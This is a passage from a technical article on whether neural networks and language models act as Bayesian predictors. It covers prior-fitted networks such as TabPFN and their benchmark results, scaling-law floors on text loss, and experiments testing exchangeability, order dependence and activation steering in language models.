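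Some networks succeed outside their training distribution. Kirsch and colleagues' transformer learned to classify clothing after training only on digits, and Kawata and colleagues' networks handled unequal gaps that never occurred in training. In both cases, the same procedure solves the old and new problems, and training was varied enough to discourage narrower solutions. Fitting a line plus a wave, by contrast, requires a procedure that neither training family rewards. The evidence so far is therefore compatible with networks generalizing broadly when one learned method covers the new data, but it gives little reason to expect them to combine two methods into a third.

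### What a prompt can add

If pretraining hasn't produced the right predictor, a well-chosen prompt might still do so. For a Bayes-optimal predictor, a prompt is more data, so it can only move the posterior within the pretraining prior. Genewein and colleagues derive from this that a long enough prompt can make the predictor almost optimal for a single target task if the prior covers that task.

After 1,000 throws with 200 heads, a predictor trained on coins of uniformly random bias gives heads a probability of 0.201, and the next 50 throws hardly change that forecast. Six throws cannot produce a forecast this close to 0.2 and this stable. One head in six gives 0.25, no heads gives 0.125, and either forecast soon moves with new data. Genewein and colleagues tried every sequence of six throws on their trained networks, and none made the forecasts optimal for a coin of bias 0.2. Six tuned vectors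 did. No sequence of throws can produce these vectors, and they put the network into a state that would normally require far more evidence.

Even the best prompt may not be enough in two cases. The first is a target that mixes several tasks, like the two-coin mixture, for which a prefix of 25 tuned vectors wasn't enough. The second is a task that the pretraining prior excludes and that requires different behavior from every task it includes. For example, a network that has memorized 64 linear relations may be unable to learn a 65th from any prompt, whereas a network that has learned ridge regression can learn any relation of the same kind from examples in the prompt. The number of pretraining tasks therefore also limits what later prompting can achieve.

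The theory doesn't strictly cover tuned vectors. In one experiment, Genewein and colleagues placed such vectors before the input of an untrained transformer with random weights. Its forecasts came close to optimal both for coins of uniformly random bias and for the two-coin mixture, but they got worse quickly beyond the 50 throws used for tuning. The same method barely affected an untrained LSTM. A random transformer evidently already contains the parts of a simple counting procedure, which may be one reason training finds such procedures early.

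Nobody can list all the tasks that a large language model's pretraining covered, so it is hard to say in advance which tasks count as new. Genewein and colleagues cite 2024 experiments by Petrov and colleagues in which tuned prefixes brought out skills that a model already had but could not add new ones. Changing the weights avoids both limits, but the network may then predict less well on the tasks it was first trained for, though users can keep a copy of the old weights for those tasks.

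## Do networks trained on simulated datasets match statisticians' methods on real data?

How a network handles new data depends on its pretraining tasks, so engineers can choose tasks that suit the data they expect. A *prior-fitted network* is pretrained on datasets simulated from a chosen prior, then applied to real datasets in one pass without further training. Nobody knows the true process that generated a real dataset, so researchers compare these networks with the methods an analyst would otherwise use. On small and medium-sized tables, the best prior-fitted networks now predict better than those methods do, even when the methods are carefully tuned. Their lead shrinks or disappears on very large tables, and on tables where the new cases come from a different time or place than the old ones.

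### Fitting a network to a prior

*Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (Müller, Hollmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method. Each training step draws a random relation from the prior, simulates a dataset from it and hides some of the outputs. The transformer receives the other examples and predicts a probability distribution for each hidden output. By the loss identity, the lower its log loss on such datasets, the closer its forecasts are to the Bayes-optimal ones for that prior.

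To train a prior-fitted network, the designer only needs to draw samples from the prior. Older ways of approximating a posterior, such as *Markov chain Monte Carlo* (MCMC), require more than this. MCMC moves randomly through the possible parameter values, visiting each in proportion to its posterior probability. At every step it has to calculate how probable the data are under the current values, and it starts again for each new dataset. A prior-fitted network takes a lot of computation to pretrain but very little to use afterwards.

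Müller and colleagues left out the markers that tell a transformer each item's position, so the order of the examples doesn't affect the prediction. For numerical outputs, their network assigns a probability to each bar of a histogram. The bars cover ranges of values that are equally probable under the prior.

The first test used Gaussian processes, which are priors over functions. An exact formula gives their Bayes-optimal forecasts, and the network's forecasts were almost indistinguishable from these and improved with more simulated datasets. When the smoothness of the functions is also unknown, no exact formula exists, but approximations can still be ranked by their loss. The network had a lower loss than two standard approximations. It was more than 200 times faster than one and at least 1,000 times faster than the other, an MCMC method.

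For real tables, Müller and colleagues used a prior over small neural networks. They drew a network's architecture, then its weights, and computed its outputs for random inputs. A Bayes-optimal predictor for this prior averages over architectures instead of searching for the best one. They compared the prior-fitted network with XGBoost, a popular form of *gradient boosting*, which adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones. On 21 real tables, with 30 labeled rows at a time, the prior-fitted network did better than XGBoost on 12, tied on two and did worse on seven. Tuning and running XGBoost took about 21 hours, compared with 13 seconds for the prior-fitted network. But the researchers had adjusted the prior beforehand on six other real tables.

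### A simulator in place of an analyst's choices

TabPFN applies the same idea to ordinary spreadsheets. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, published in *Nature*, describe how they simulate a table:

1. Draw the number of rows and columns and a level of difficulty.
2. Draw a random causal graph, a set of nodes joined by arrows that never form a loop. Each arrow stands for a random function, such as a small neural network, a decision tree or a rule that sorts values into categories.
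3. For each row, feed random numbers into the nodes where the graph starts and pass the results along the arrows, adding noise at each one.
4. Pick some nodes at random as the input columns and another as the column to predict.
5. Distort or round some of the values and delete others, to imitate the defects of real tables.

The column to predict can be anywhere in the graph, so the other columns may be its causes, its effects or neither. Pretraining used about 100 million such tables and took two weeks on eight consumer graphics cards. The transformer represents each cell with its own list of numbers and applies attention first across each row, then down each column.

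An analyst with a new table normally decides whether to fit a straight line or a set of trees, how strong a penalty to use and how to fill in missing values, then checks the candidate models on held-out rows. TabPFN's simulator generates tables that call for different choices, so a network must do in-context algorithm selection on a large scale to predict well on all of them.

The method still depends on human judgment because people design the simulator. They decide how often each kind of relation appears, and those frequencies are the prior. To teach the network to handle missing values, they delete values from the simulated tables instead of writing a rule for filling the gaps.

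### Scores on small and medium-sized tables

Hollmann and colleagues tested TabPFN on 29 real classification tables and 28 regression tables, with at most 10,000 rows, 500 input columns and ten classes. They gave the rival methods up to four hours of tuning per table. They rescaled the scores on each table so that the best method got 1 and the worst got 0. CatBoost, another gradient-boosting program, was the strongest rival with default settings on the classification tables.

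| Task | Settings | TabPFN | CatBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Default | 0.939 | 0.752 |
| Classification | Tuned | 0.952 | 0.822 |
| Regression | Default | 0.923 | 0.872 |
| Regression | Tuned | 0.968 | 0.875 |

TabPFN won on most tables, though CatBoost won on some. In classification, TabPFN running for 2.8 seconds outperformed a combination of the strongest other methods tuned for four hours. Rescaling the scores may make the differences look larger than they are. If the best and worst methods on a table score 0.90 and 0.85, a rescaled difference of 0.13 is a difference of 0.0065 in the original scores.

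Developers who choose their own test tables may pick ones that favor their method, so a shared benchmark is better evidence. Erickson and colleagues built one, *TabArena* (2025), from 51 tables they selected out of 1,053. In their first results, from June 2025, prior-fitted networks and other neural networks did about as well as or better than gradient boosting, though the prior-fitted networks were restricted to small tables.

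The networks' lead has since grown. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a September report from Prior Labs, the company behind TabPFN, ranks the company's new network first among 89 methods on TabArena. The top ten are all either pretrained networks for tables, run with default settings, or systems that automatically tune and combine many models. TabPFN-3.5 leads Google's TabFM by 84 points on the Elo scale, a rating system borrowed from chess. On the usual version of that scale, it would win about 62 percent of direct comparisons. Its best version, which uses extra computation, beats the strongest non-pretrained method on 96 percent of the data splits.

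These figures come from the developer, and the benchmark is not fully independent either. Four of TabArena's seven authors also worked on *TabPFN-3* (2026), the report on the previous version. But the success of rival networks makes it unlikely that pretraining on simulated tables works only for its inventors. One rival, TabFM, trained on hundreds of millions of tables generated from causal graphs, according to *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026). Another, Mitra, used a mixture of causal graphs and tree ensembles.

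Some developers also train their networks on real data. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) lists one version of TabPFN that was pretrained on simulated tables and then on real ones. If such a network scores well, the real tables may be part of the reason, so its score is weaker evidence that simulated data alone is enough.

The size limits have also risen. The first TabPFN could handle 1,000 rows and 100 columns, and Prior Labs gives a limit of one million rows and 6,000 columns for TabPFN-3.5. By default, TabPFN-3.5 now averages the predictions from eight passes over reordered copies of the table. Above 128,000 rows, its computing time grows with the square of the number of rows.

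### Where tuned methods still win

TabArena covers tables whose rows are independent draws from one population, so the test rows resemble the training rows. But a hospital may want predictions for next year's patients, or for patients at a new site. In *Beyond IID* (2026), Purucker and colleagues, several of whom also work on TabPFN, built BeyondArena, a benchmark that includes such cases. According to Prior Labs, even the best pretrained networks did worse than tuned conventional methods when the test rows came from a later time or a new group, and on tables with many rows or columns, free text, or categorical columns with very many values.

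Prior Labs designed TabPFN-3.5 to fix these weaknesses, and reports that it ranks first overall on BeyondArena. Tuned combinations of ordinary neural networks still do best on large tables and on predictions for later times and new groups, though TabPFN-3.5 matches the best rivals on those predictions when tables have at most 100,000 rows. For some of the group tests, Prior Labs gave its own networks each row's group, which departs slightly from the benchmark's usual procedure.

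Gradient boosting has recently won some comparisons on medical data. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) compares it with TabPFN-3 on eight medical datasets, including the intensive care datasets MIMIC and eICU.

| Dataset | XGBoost | LightGBM (also gradient boosting) | TabPFN-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.828 | 0.819 | 0.842 |
| Heart | 0.885 | 0.880 | 0.901 |
| Breast cancer | 0.988 | 0.990 | 0.995 |
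| MIMIC | 0.819 | 0.817 | 0.792 |
| eICU | 0.792 | 0.789 | 0.759 |

On the other three datasets, all the methods score within 0.002 of one another. The trees' lead on the intensive care data is several times the reported margins of error, but TabPFN-3's lead on the heart data is well within them. *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* reports a tie in another comparison on medical records. An analyst with clinical data has good reason to try both trees and tabular foundation models.

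### Supplying a different prior

A prior-fitted network's prior is fixed in its weights, so a user who knows that the simulator is wrong for a particular field can't easily correct the prior. In *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning*, Zhu, Oermann and Cho (2026) let the user supply a prior by placing datasets from related tasks before the dataset of interest. The network infers from these datasets which relations are likely.

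Suppose a coefficient has a normal prior with variance 1 and the noise variance is 0.25. The only example has input 1 and output 2. If the related datasets show that such coefficients are usually near 4, the best estimate is

$$\frac{4/1+2/0.25}{1/1+1/0.25}=2.4$$

If they are usually near −4, the estimate is 0.8. After 20 examples with the same input and an average output of 2, the two estimates are 2.02 and 1.93. The related datasets therefore affect the estimate most when the new dataset is small.

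Zhu and colleagues trained a small transformer on sequences of this kind, with 20 related datasets of 50 examples each. The coefficients within a sequence varied around a shared average between −8 and 8. In linear regression, the transformer's forecasts closely matched those of an MCMC calculation that inferred the average from the same datasets. A transformer without the related datasets did worse. When the true average lay outside the training range and the new dataset was small, the transformer did better than the MCMC calculation, which was limited to averages within that range.

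The researchers tested whether the network treated all the examples as one large dataset. They kept five examples of a new task fixed and swapped the related datasets. The network's forecasts stayed much closer to those of a Bayesian predictor with the correct prior than to those of one that pooled all the examples.

The transformer failed when very large coefficients became common, unless its pretraining had included similar priors. The MCMC calculation, restricted to the same range of priors, failed in nearly the same cases, which is good evidence that the transformer's forecasts approximate Bayesian ones.

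### Estimating quantities instead of predicting outputs

Scientists often care less about the next output than about a quantity behind the data, such as a drug's effect, which forecasts of single outputs may not reveal. If two columns are almost identical, forecasts depend only on the sum of their coefficients, and the data can't distinguish coefficients of 1 and 1 from coefficients of 0 and 2. A full posterior shows this ambiguity. Reuter and colleagues, in *Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference in Context?* (2025), extended prior-fitted networks from forecasts to posteriors over a model's parameters. Users can sample from such a posterior to estimate the uncertainty of any quantity that depends on the parameters. But the quality of the samples depends on how accurate the network is, and Hermans and colleagues found in 2022 that posteriors from networks trained on simulations can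 be overconfident.

Yan and colleagues ask only for an estimate and an interval, not a full posterior, but they judge these by two standards from classical statistics, efficiency and coverage. An estimator is efficient if no well-behaved alternative has a lower variance in large samples. For normally distributed data, for example, the average and the median both approach the true center as the sample grows, but the median needs about 57 percent more data for the same precision. Coverage is the share of repeated datasets in which the interval contains the true value. If a method understates its standard error by a third, its "95 percent" intervals contain the true value only 81 percent of the time.

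Meeting both standards is hard when the data also depend on unknown functions. For instance, to estimate a treatment's effect from hospital records, a statistician has to model how age and health affect both recovery and the chance of being treated. Statisticians usually estimate these functions for each dataset, then apply a correction derived for the particular quantity they are estimating.

Yan and colleagues' transformer does neither. It receives a dataset with $n$ rows and a code for the quantity wanted, and it returns an estimate $b$ and a variance $V$. The simulator supplies the true value β, and training minimizes

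$$\tfrac12\ln V+\frac{n(\beta-b)^2}{2V}$$

The expected loss is lowest when $b$ is the posterior mean. Setting the derivative with respect to $V$ to zero then gives $V$ equal to $n$ times the posterior variance. The 95 percent interval for a single quantity is $b\pm1.96\sqrt{V/n}$.

They prove that, for a suitable prior, the posterior mean is efficient for every quantity in the chosen family. It adjusts for many possible features of the population at once, and as the number of features grows, these adjustments come to include the correction a statistician would have derived. A well-trained transformer inherits this efficiency, and the coverage of its intervals approaches 95 percent for all but a vanishing share of test populations. The proof has demanding assumptions:

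- The populations must have very smooth distributions. With ten continuous variables, the joint density needs more than 15 derivatives, roughly speaking.
- The prior must be nearly flat over distances comparable to the sampling error, so that it doesn't pull the estimates to one side. It must also become more complex as the datasets grow, whereas developers normally pretrain a network once.
- As in the theorems described earlier, the simulator must produce populations like those in the test often enough, and training must come close to the lowest possible loss.

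In experiments on four kinds of quantity, including average treatment effects and mean survival times, the transformer generally had the lowest error and took about 0.02 seconds per dataset. Its intervals covered the true value close to 95 percent of the time, while several other methods' intervals were too narrow. Each coverage figure comes from 100 simulated datasets, so it has a standard error of about 2 percentage points.

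Yan and colleagues also tested the transformer on a benchmark that combines data on 747 real children in a program for premature infants with simulated outcomes, so the true effect is known. The transformer's average error was 0.055, compared with 0.069 for CausalPFN (an earlier prior-fitted network) and 0.094 for a standard doubly robust method, which combines models of treatment and outcome. This is a better test than more data from the simulator used for training, because that simulator produced neither the children's characteristics nor the outcome formulas. The theory doesn't explain the advantage over doubly robust methods, which are also efficient in large samples. Yan and colleagues suspect that the simulator's prior contains useful information about the unknown functions, even though their theorems assume a nearly flat prior.

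### When real data do not resemble the simulations

The prior a network learns from simulations can mislead it on real data that differ from them, even if it helps on similar data. Suppose the simulations had independent rows, but a real table contains 200 patients from each of five hospitals, and outcomes vary with variance 1 between hospitals and variance 1 between patients within a hospital. Treating the 1,000 rows as independent gives the overall average a standard error of 0.045. The correct figure is 0.45, because the data cover only five hospitals. If a network made this mistake, its predictions for a sixth hospital would be far too confident.

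Designers can respond by changing the simulator. For TabPFN-3.5, Prior Labs added simulated tables whose test rows come from a new group, and the model's scores on such data rose. The company also doubled the network's width and changed how it encodes cells, so the added tables may account for only part of the increase.

Zhu and colleagues' experiments on real temperature records show how much a mismatch between training and test data can increase error. The network learned from the records themselves, without a simulator. It predicted air temperature from place, time and elevation, with or without two related datasets from the same region. When training covered all of 2019, the related datasets reduced the squared error from 0.004 to 0.003 on other data from that year. The researchers then trained on the first half of the year and tested on the second. The related datasets still helped slightly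 on held-out data from the end of the training period, so that check favored including them, but they raised the squared error from 0.007 to 1.254 in the second half of the year.

A mismatch can be harder to notice in causal questions, because real data never show the true effect. Yan and colleagues cite a 2026 result by Melnychuk and colleagues that a prior-fitted network's estimate of a treatment effect can keep a bias from the prior. The bias comes from *confounding*, in which the same characteristics influence both treatment and outcome. Melnychuk and colleagues remove it with a kind of correction statisticians already use, which requires extra calculations for every dataset.

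Good benchmark scores are evidence that a simulator's prior suits the benchmark's tables, at least better than rival methods' assumptions do. They don't measure how close the network's predictions are to the best possible ones. If a network has a log loss of 0.50 bits on a real table and its closest rival has 0.52, the lowest achievable loss might be 0.49 or 0.30. A network could also be Bayes-optimal for its simulator and still lose to gradient boosting on intensive care data.

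Many scores also ignore part of the forecast. According to *Position* (2026), which examines claims of record performance, TabArena uses ROC AUC to score its two-class tasks, which make up 30 of its 51 tasks. ROC AUC is the probability that a method ranks a random member of one class above a random member of the other. Halving every forecast probability would leave the score unchanged but could greatly increase the log loss.

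To test for optimality, researchers need a prior whose exact answer they can compute. *Universal priors* (2026) compares a transformer pretrained on simulated data with the exact Bayesian estimator for mixtures of two, five and ten possible distributions. The distance between their estimates was small relative to the exact estimator's regret, though the researchers had deliberately picked mixtures with large regret. TabPFN's simulator is much more complicated. Yan and colleagues point out that simulators for tables often define their priors only through the sampling procedure, with no formula for the probabilities, so there is usually no exact posterior to compare the network with.

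## Do language models' next-word probabilities follow Bayes's rule?

Nobody can write down the process that generates ordinary text, let alone a prior over such processes, so we don't know the Bayes-optimal forecast of the next word or how far a language model falls short of it. Researchers can estimate the lowest achievable loss from how losses fall as models grow, or they can prompt a model with data from a simple source, such as coin flips, and compare its forecasts with the optimal ones. With simple sources, language models usually shift their forecasts in the right direction, and some come within a few hundredths of a bit of the optimum after enough examples. But their first forecasts are often poor, the order of the examples matters, and recent examples often have too much influence when the source is fixed.

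### The lowest achievable loss on text

A model's average loss on text falls as its size $N$ and its amount of training text $D$ grow, but each increase helps less than the one before. Researchers often describe this with the formula

$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

and fit its constants to the losses of many models. The constant $E$ is the *irreducible loss*, which remains however large the model and its training set become. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) identifies it with the conditional entropy of text, the uncertainty about the next word that remains given the words before it. By the loss identity, that is the loss of the Bayes-optimal predictor.

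Subtracting $E$ from a model's loss would give the gap if $E$ equaled this entropy exactly. But $E$ is only an estimate of where the loss will level off, and curves that level off at different values can look alike over the measured range. Suppose three models, each ten times as large as the last, have losses of about 0.60, 0.54 and 0.50 bits per byte (a byte is roughly one letter of English). If $k$ is the number of tenfold increases, the formula $0.40+0.20\times0.7^k$ gives 0.600, 0.540 and 0.498, and $0.45+0.15\times0.6^k$ gives 0.600, 0.540 and 0.504. Both formulas fit well, but the largest model's loss is about 0.10 bits per byte above where the first curve levels off and about 0.05 above where the second does.

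The curve may also level off above the entropy because all the models share a limitation. In an earlier section, the coin predictor that sees only the latest throw never gets below 0.90 bits per throw, although the Bayes-optimal loss settles at 0.72. A fit to the losses of such predictors would put the floor at 0.90 rather than 0.72. Language models, likewise, can use only a limited amount of preceding text. As *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) points out, conditional entropy depends on the data, not the model, and never rises as the context gets longer. A model that can read more text may therefore have a lower floor.

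*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) gives one of the newest estimates, a fitted floor of 0.458 bits per byte for recent text. The lowest loss the researchers measured was 0.481 bits per byte, for DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base. If the floor were right, that model would lose only 0.024 bits per byte more than the Bayes-optimal predictor, or about 5 percent. But the researchers warn that measured losses are not entropy estimates, and their results changed with the floor they assumed. A measured loss sets an upper limit on the floor, but no measurement shows how far below that limit the floor might be.

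Compression programs also give upper limits on the entropy of English. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) notes that these programs start with no knowledge and learn as they process the text, so their results include the extra bits they use while learning, whereas language models are trained in advance.

Even if we knew the exact floor on average loss, we would learn little about in-context learning, because the floor is an average over ordinary text. Prompts that list coin flips are so rare in that text that large errors on them would hardly change a model's average loss.

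### Two tests that work for any prior

If a Bayesian predictor models its examples as independent draws from one fixed but unknown source, its forecasts must have two properties, whatever its prior over sources.

*Exchangeability* means that reordering a sequence doesn't change its probability. Under the uniform prior, for example, heads-heads-tails and tails-heads-heads both have probability 1/12. The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that, under mild conditions, if a predictor's sequences are exchangeable at every length, its forecasts are Bayesian for some prior over fixed sources.

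The *martingale property* means that a model's forecasts do not drift, on average, when it continues a sequence with its own samples. These samples contain no new information about the source. Formally, the next item and every later one must have the same forecast:

$$P(Z_{n+1}=z\mid z_1,\dots,z_n)=P(Z_{n+k}=z\mid z_1,\dots,z_n)\quad\text{for every }k$$

For example, suppose two predictors have seen two heads in three throws and both forecast heads with probability 0.6. The uniform-prior predictor would move to 0.667 after another head and to 0.5 after a tail. The other would move to 0.8 or 0.4. Their average forecasts one throw later are

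$$0.6\times0.667+0.4\times0.5=0.60$$
$$0.6\times0.8+0.4\times0.4=0.64$$

The second predictor violates the martingale property because its own sample raises its forecast on average. Every exchangeable predictor has the martingale property, so a violation also rules out exchangeability. However, a predictor can have the martingale property without being exchangeable.

### Feeding models their own samples

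In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) ran such tests on Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some cases, GPT-4. They gave each model a list of examples, had it continue the list many times, and checked whether the averages and correlations in the continuations drifted. To allow for chance, they ran the same checks on samples from an exact Bayesian predictor.

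| Data | Examples given | Items generated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins of bias 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 | 50 | 25 | Mostly consistent, with GPT-4 the main exception |
| The same coins | 50 | 100 | More frequent violations |
| Normally distributed numbers | 100 | 50 | Clear violations in every model tested except GPT-3.5 |
| Sentences about patients' symptoms and disease | 80 | 40 | Violations in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |

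Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian. Their evidence from long coin continuations is weaker because small faults accumulate. If a model has a 1 percent chance of departing from the task at each step, the chance of at least one departure is 22 percent over 25 steps and 63 percent over 100. The researchers acknowledge this and therefore rely mainly on short continuations. The violations with numbers and sentences are harder to dismiss because they occurred in continuations of only 50 and 40 items.

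They also used the continuations to measure uncertainty about the source. A forecast of 0.5 may reflect good evidence that the coin is fair or almost no evidence. Under the uniform prior, the share of heads in very long continuations has a standard deviation of 0.22 after one head and one tail, and 0.05 after 50 of each. In Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5, this spread shrank more slowly than Bayes's rule requires as the number of examples grew. GPT-3.5's spread was also too small when it had few examples. The larger GPT-3 and Mistral-7B came closer to the Bayesian rate.

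### The cost of depending on order

A violation does not show how much worse a model's predictions are. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, measure this cost in log loss. Let $b$ be the Bayes-optimal forecast for a set of examples, $q_g$ the model's forecast when the examples come in order $g$, and $\bar q$ the average of those forecasts over orders. Then

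$$\mathbb{E}_g\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(b\,\|\,q_g)\big]=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(b\,\|\,\bar q)+J,\qquad J\ge0$$

where $J$ is the extra loss from using a single order instead of averaging. If the right forecast is 0.5 and a model gives 0.6 for one order and 0.4 for the other, its average is perfect, but it loses 0.029 bits on either order.

With 256 examples in a single order, the 7-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 had a gap of 0.020 bits for coins and 0.039 bits for sources with four symbols. The 14-billion-parameter version had gaps of 0.011 and 0.022 bits. After averaging over orders, all four gaps were at most 0.005 bits. The comparison is approximate because Chlon and colleagues measured the divergence in one direction for single orders and in the opposite direction for averages. They also mixed 1 percent of a uniform forecast into the model's probabilities. Still, most of the gap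 on a single order seems to come from the order itself, which is why they call the models Bayesian in expectation.

Short sequences provide better evidence than long ones, because at 256 examples simple counting gives almost the same forecasts as Bayes's rule. After four examples, the averaged forecasts were much closer to the Bayesian ones than to raw frequencies. The researchers could not clearly tell whether the forecasts better matched their Bayesian reference, which adds one half to each count, or the add-one rule. Both are consistent with a Bayesian reading, since the add-one rule is Bayes-optimal for a uniform prior.

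Linear regression was harder for the models. After 100 examples with one input, the smaller model's prediction of the next output digit was 0.131 bits from the optimum. With two inputs, it was 0.318 bits away, and the larger model did no better.

#### Why order matters

Attention compares items by content, so transformers usually receive a *position encoding* that marks each item's position. To test whether the encoding causes the dependence on order, Chlon and colleagues kept the smaller Qwen model's weights fixed and restarted the position numbers at each example. The variation between orders fell 21-fold, although the loss rose by 3 percent. In a control task where the first example mattered most, so that position information was essential, the same change raised the loss from 0.12 to 0.66.

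The researchers also trained small transformers from scratch on coin flips. The forecasts depended very slightly on the order of the flips with any of four position encodings, but did not depend on it without one. The researchers infer that the encoding causes the dependence, not the transformer design. This holds for their networks, which pooled all positions equally in the final step, so order could not matter without an encoding. In an ordinary language model, each position can attend only to earlier ones, which also provides information about order, so removing the encoding might not remove the dependence.

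On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, averaging over orders lowered Qwen's loss by only 0.003 bits. When the prompt contained passages of evidence in arbitrary order, averaging lowered the loss by 0.15 bits per token for Qwen but only 0.014 for a Llama model. The loss due to order dependence therefore varies greatly by task and model.

Chlon and colleagues also altered activations, which earlier work on probes had not done. In two late layers, they replaced a small part of Qwen's activations with the corresponding part from a prompt with different counts. This moved the forecast 85 to 88 percent of the way to the other prompt's forecast, while random replacements of the same size had no such effect. The forecast therefore depends on the replaced part, but in layers this late, that part may contain a nearly finished forecast instead of the counts.

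### Coins in a prompt

*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) examines where models' forecasts start as well as how they change. The researchers measured the probabilities that several small open models gave to "heads" and "tails", using 50 phrasings such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on". Every model gave heads the higher probability. The researchers then added a sentence stating how often the coin lands on heads. This had little effect on models with no training beyond pretraining, which still gave heads a probability of about 60 to 80 percent. Instruction-tuned versions did somewhat better, especially for coins that always land on the same side. In a family of models ranging from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, size made little difference.

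Actual throws helped more than the description. Three throws improved the forecasts considerably, but even 100 did not fully correct them. Gupta and colleagues conclude that most of the error comes from poor priors rather than faulty updating.

Their next experiment complicates this conclusion. They gave the models 50 throws of a coin with bias 0.75, followed by 50 with bias 0.25. Ordinary counting didn't describe the forecasts well, so the researchers multiplied the old counts by a factor γ before adding each new throw:

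$$\text{heads}\leftarrow\gamma\,\text{heads}+1\text{ if heads},\qquad \text{tails}\leftarrow\gamma\,\text{tails}+1\text{ if tails}$$

With γ = 1, every throw counts equally. The best-fitting values ranged from 0.31 for an instruction-tuned Gemma model to 0.91 for an instruction-tuned Mistral model. The total weight of all past throws can never exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 11 throws for the highest value and 1.4 for the lowest, although Gupta and colleagues call the discount slight. Such updating would be seriously wrong for a fixed coin, because the forecasts would keep fluctuating however many throws the model had seen.

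The problem remains in newer tests. *BayesBench* (2026) showed language models 100 coin flips one at a time and compared their forecasts with Bayesian forecasts that start from a uniform prior. Smaller models' forecasts were often too close to one half, while larger models' forecasts were often too close to 0 or 1. Part of this apparent overconfidence may come from the prompt, which asks the model to "Predict the next flip". If heads is more likely, the best single guess is heads, so a model that puts nearly all its probability on "heads" may be giving its best guess instead of estimating how often heads comes up.

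### Adapting faster than an observer of a fixed source

Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, tested how a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, responds when the average of the numbers in its prompt suddenly changes. The prompt listed 1,000 random numbers with mean 300 and standard deviation 100, then switched to numbers with mean 700 and the same standard deviation. The average of the model's forecast moved quickly to 700. The forecast's spread widened after the switch and took about 300 tokens to return to normal.

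For comparison, the researchers calculated what an ideal Bayesian observer would forecast if it assumed that the source never changes. After $n_2$ numbers from the new source, its average forecast is approximately

$$\frac{300\times1000+700\,n_2}{1000+n_2}$$

The ideal forecast under the wrong assumption is only 336 after 100 new numbers. After 1,000 it is 500, which is not typical of either source. Llama's forecast moved to the new mean much faster, so it was better.

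A prior that allows occasional changes makes fast adaptation reasonable. Suppose each number has a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a new segment with a mean anywhere between 0 and 1,000, and the standard deviation is known to be 100. A first value of 700 is so unlikely under the old mean that the odds of a change rise to about 0.75 to 1, and a second 700 raises them above 1,500 to 1.

This prior explains Llama's estimates of the spread less well. Even a predictor that had to estimate the mean and spread from scratch would be within about 10 percent of the correct spread after 20 new numbers, much sooner than Llama. When the source switched back and forth repeatedly, however, Llama adapted faster each time, which would be sensible for a predictor that is unsure how often sources change and also learns this from the sequence.

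### Examples as evidence and steering as a prior

A language model's forecasts also depend on its activations, which experimenters can alter directly. In *activation steering*, they add a fixed list of numbers, multiplied by a strength $m$, to the activations of one layer. They typically find this list by subtracting the average activations for one kind of prompt from those for another. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) propose that steering acts like a change of prior and that examples in the prompt act as evidence.

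They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 yes-or-no answers that fitted a persona, such as a narcissist or a moral nihilist, then measured the probability that its next answer would fit. Their formula for the log odds of such an answer after $N$ examples is

$$\log\text{odds}=b+a\,m+\gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

where $b$ stands for the original prior and $am$ for the effect of steering. Suppose $b$ is −6, $\gamma$ is 1 and $\alpha$ is 0.5. Without steering, the persona becomes more likely than not after 36 examples, because the square root of 36 is 6. If steering adds 2 to the log odds, 16 examples are enough. A small change in steering can therefore greatly change how many examples it takes to switch the model's behavior.

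The formula's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit had an average correlation of 0.98 with observed behavior. It has only four fitted constants for each persona. Bigelow and colleagues fitted it to averages over many prompts, so behavior on a single prompt may follow it less closely. They considered only two alternatives at a time, the persona and its opposite. Behavior stopped following the formula when steering was strong, and in some other models, such as phi-4-mini-instruct, steering had no clear effect.

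The data support adding the two effects more directly than they support the labels "prior" and "evidence", because a fixed extra piece of evidence would shift the log odds by a constant, just as a new prior would. The examples also count for less than they would under Bayes's rule if they were independent. Evidence from independent examples would grow in proportion to $N$, but with $\alpha=0.5$ the first four examples count for as much as the next 12. A Bayesian predictor could discount the examples if its prior treated them as partly repetitive, but the power law comes from earlier measurements, not from such a prior.

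Steering may also change more than the odds between two alternatives. When Sarfati and colleagues moved activations in a straight line from those for a mean of 300 toward those for a mean of 700, the forecast's spread grew far beyond the correct value of 100. The spread stayed close to 100 when they instead followed the curved path that the model's own activations trace between those means.

### Should a model of text treat examples as exchangeable?

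A defender of the Bayesian account can reply that these tests assume the wrong prior. Text has an order and its sources change, as when an author moves to a new topic or a list ends, so a predictor trained on text should allow for this. Xie and colleagues' theorem, for instance, treats documents as hidden Markov models, in which order matters.

A Bayes-optimal predictor for changing sources fails both tests. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance before each throw that someone replaces the coin with one whose bias is drawn uniformly at random. If the optimal forecast for heads on the next throw is 0.8, the forecast for the throw after it is $0.9\times0.8+0.1\times0.5=0.77$, and for the 25th throw ahead it is 0.52. This drift is correct, even though it violates the martingale property. The networks that matched the optimal forecasts for switching coins in earlier experiments should fail for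 the same reason.

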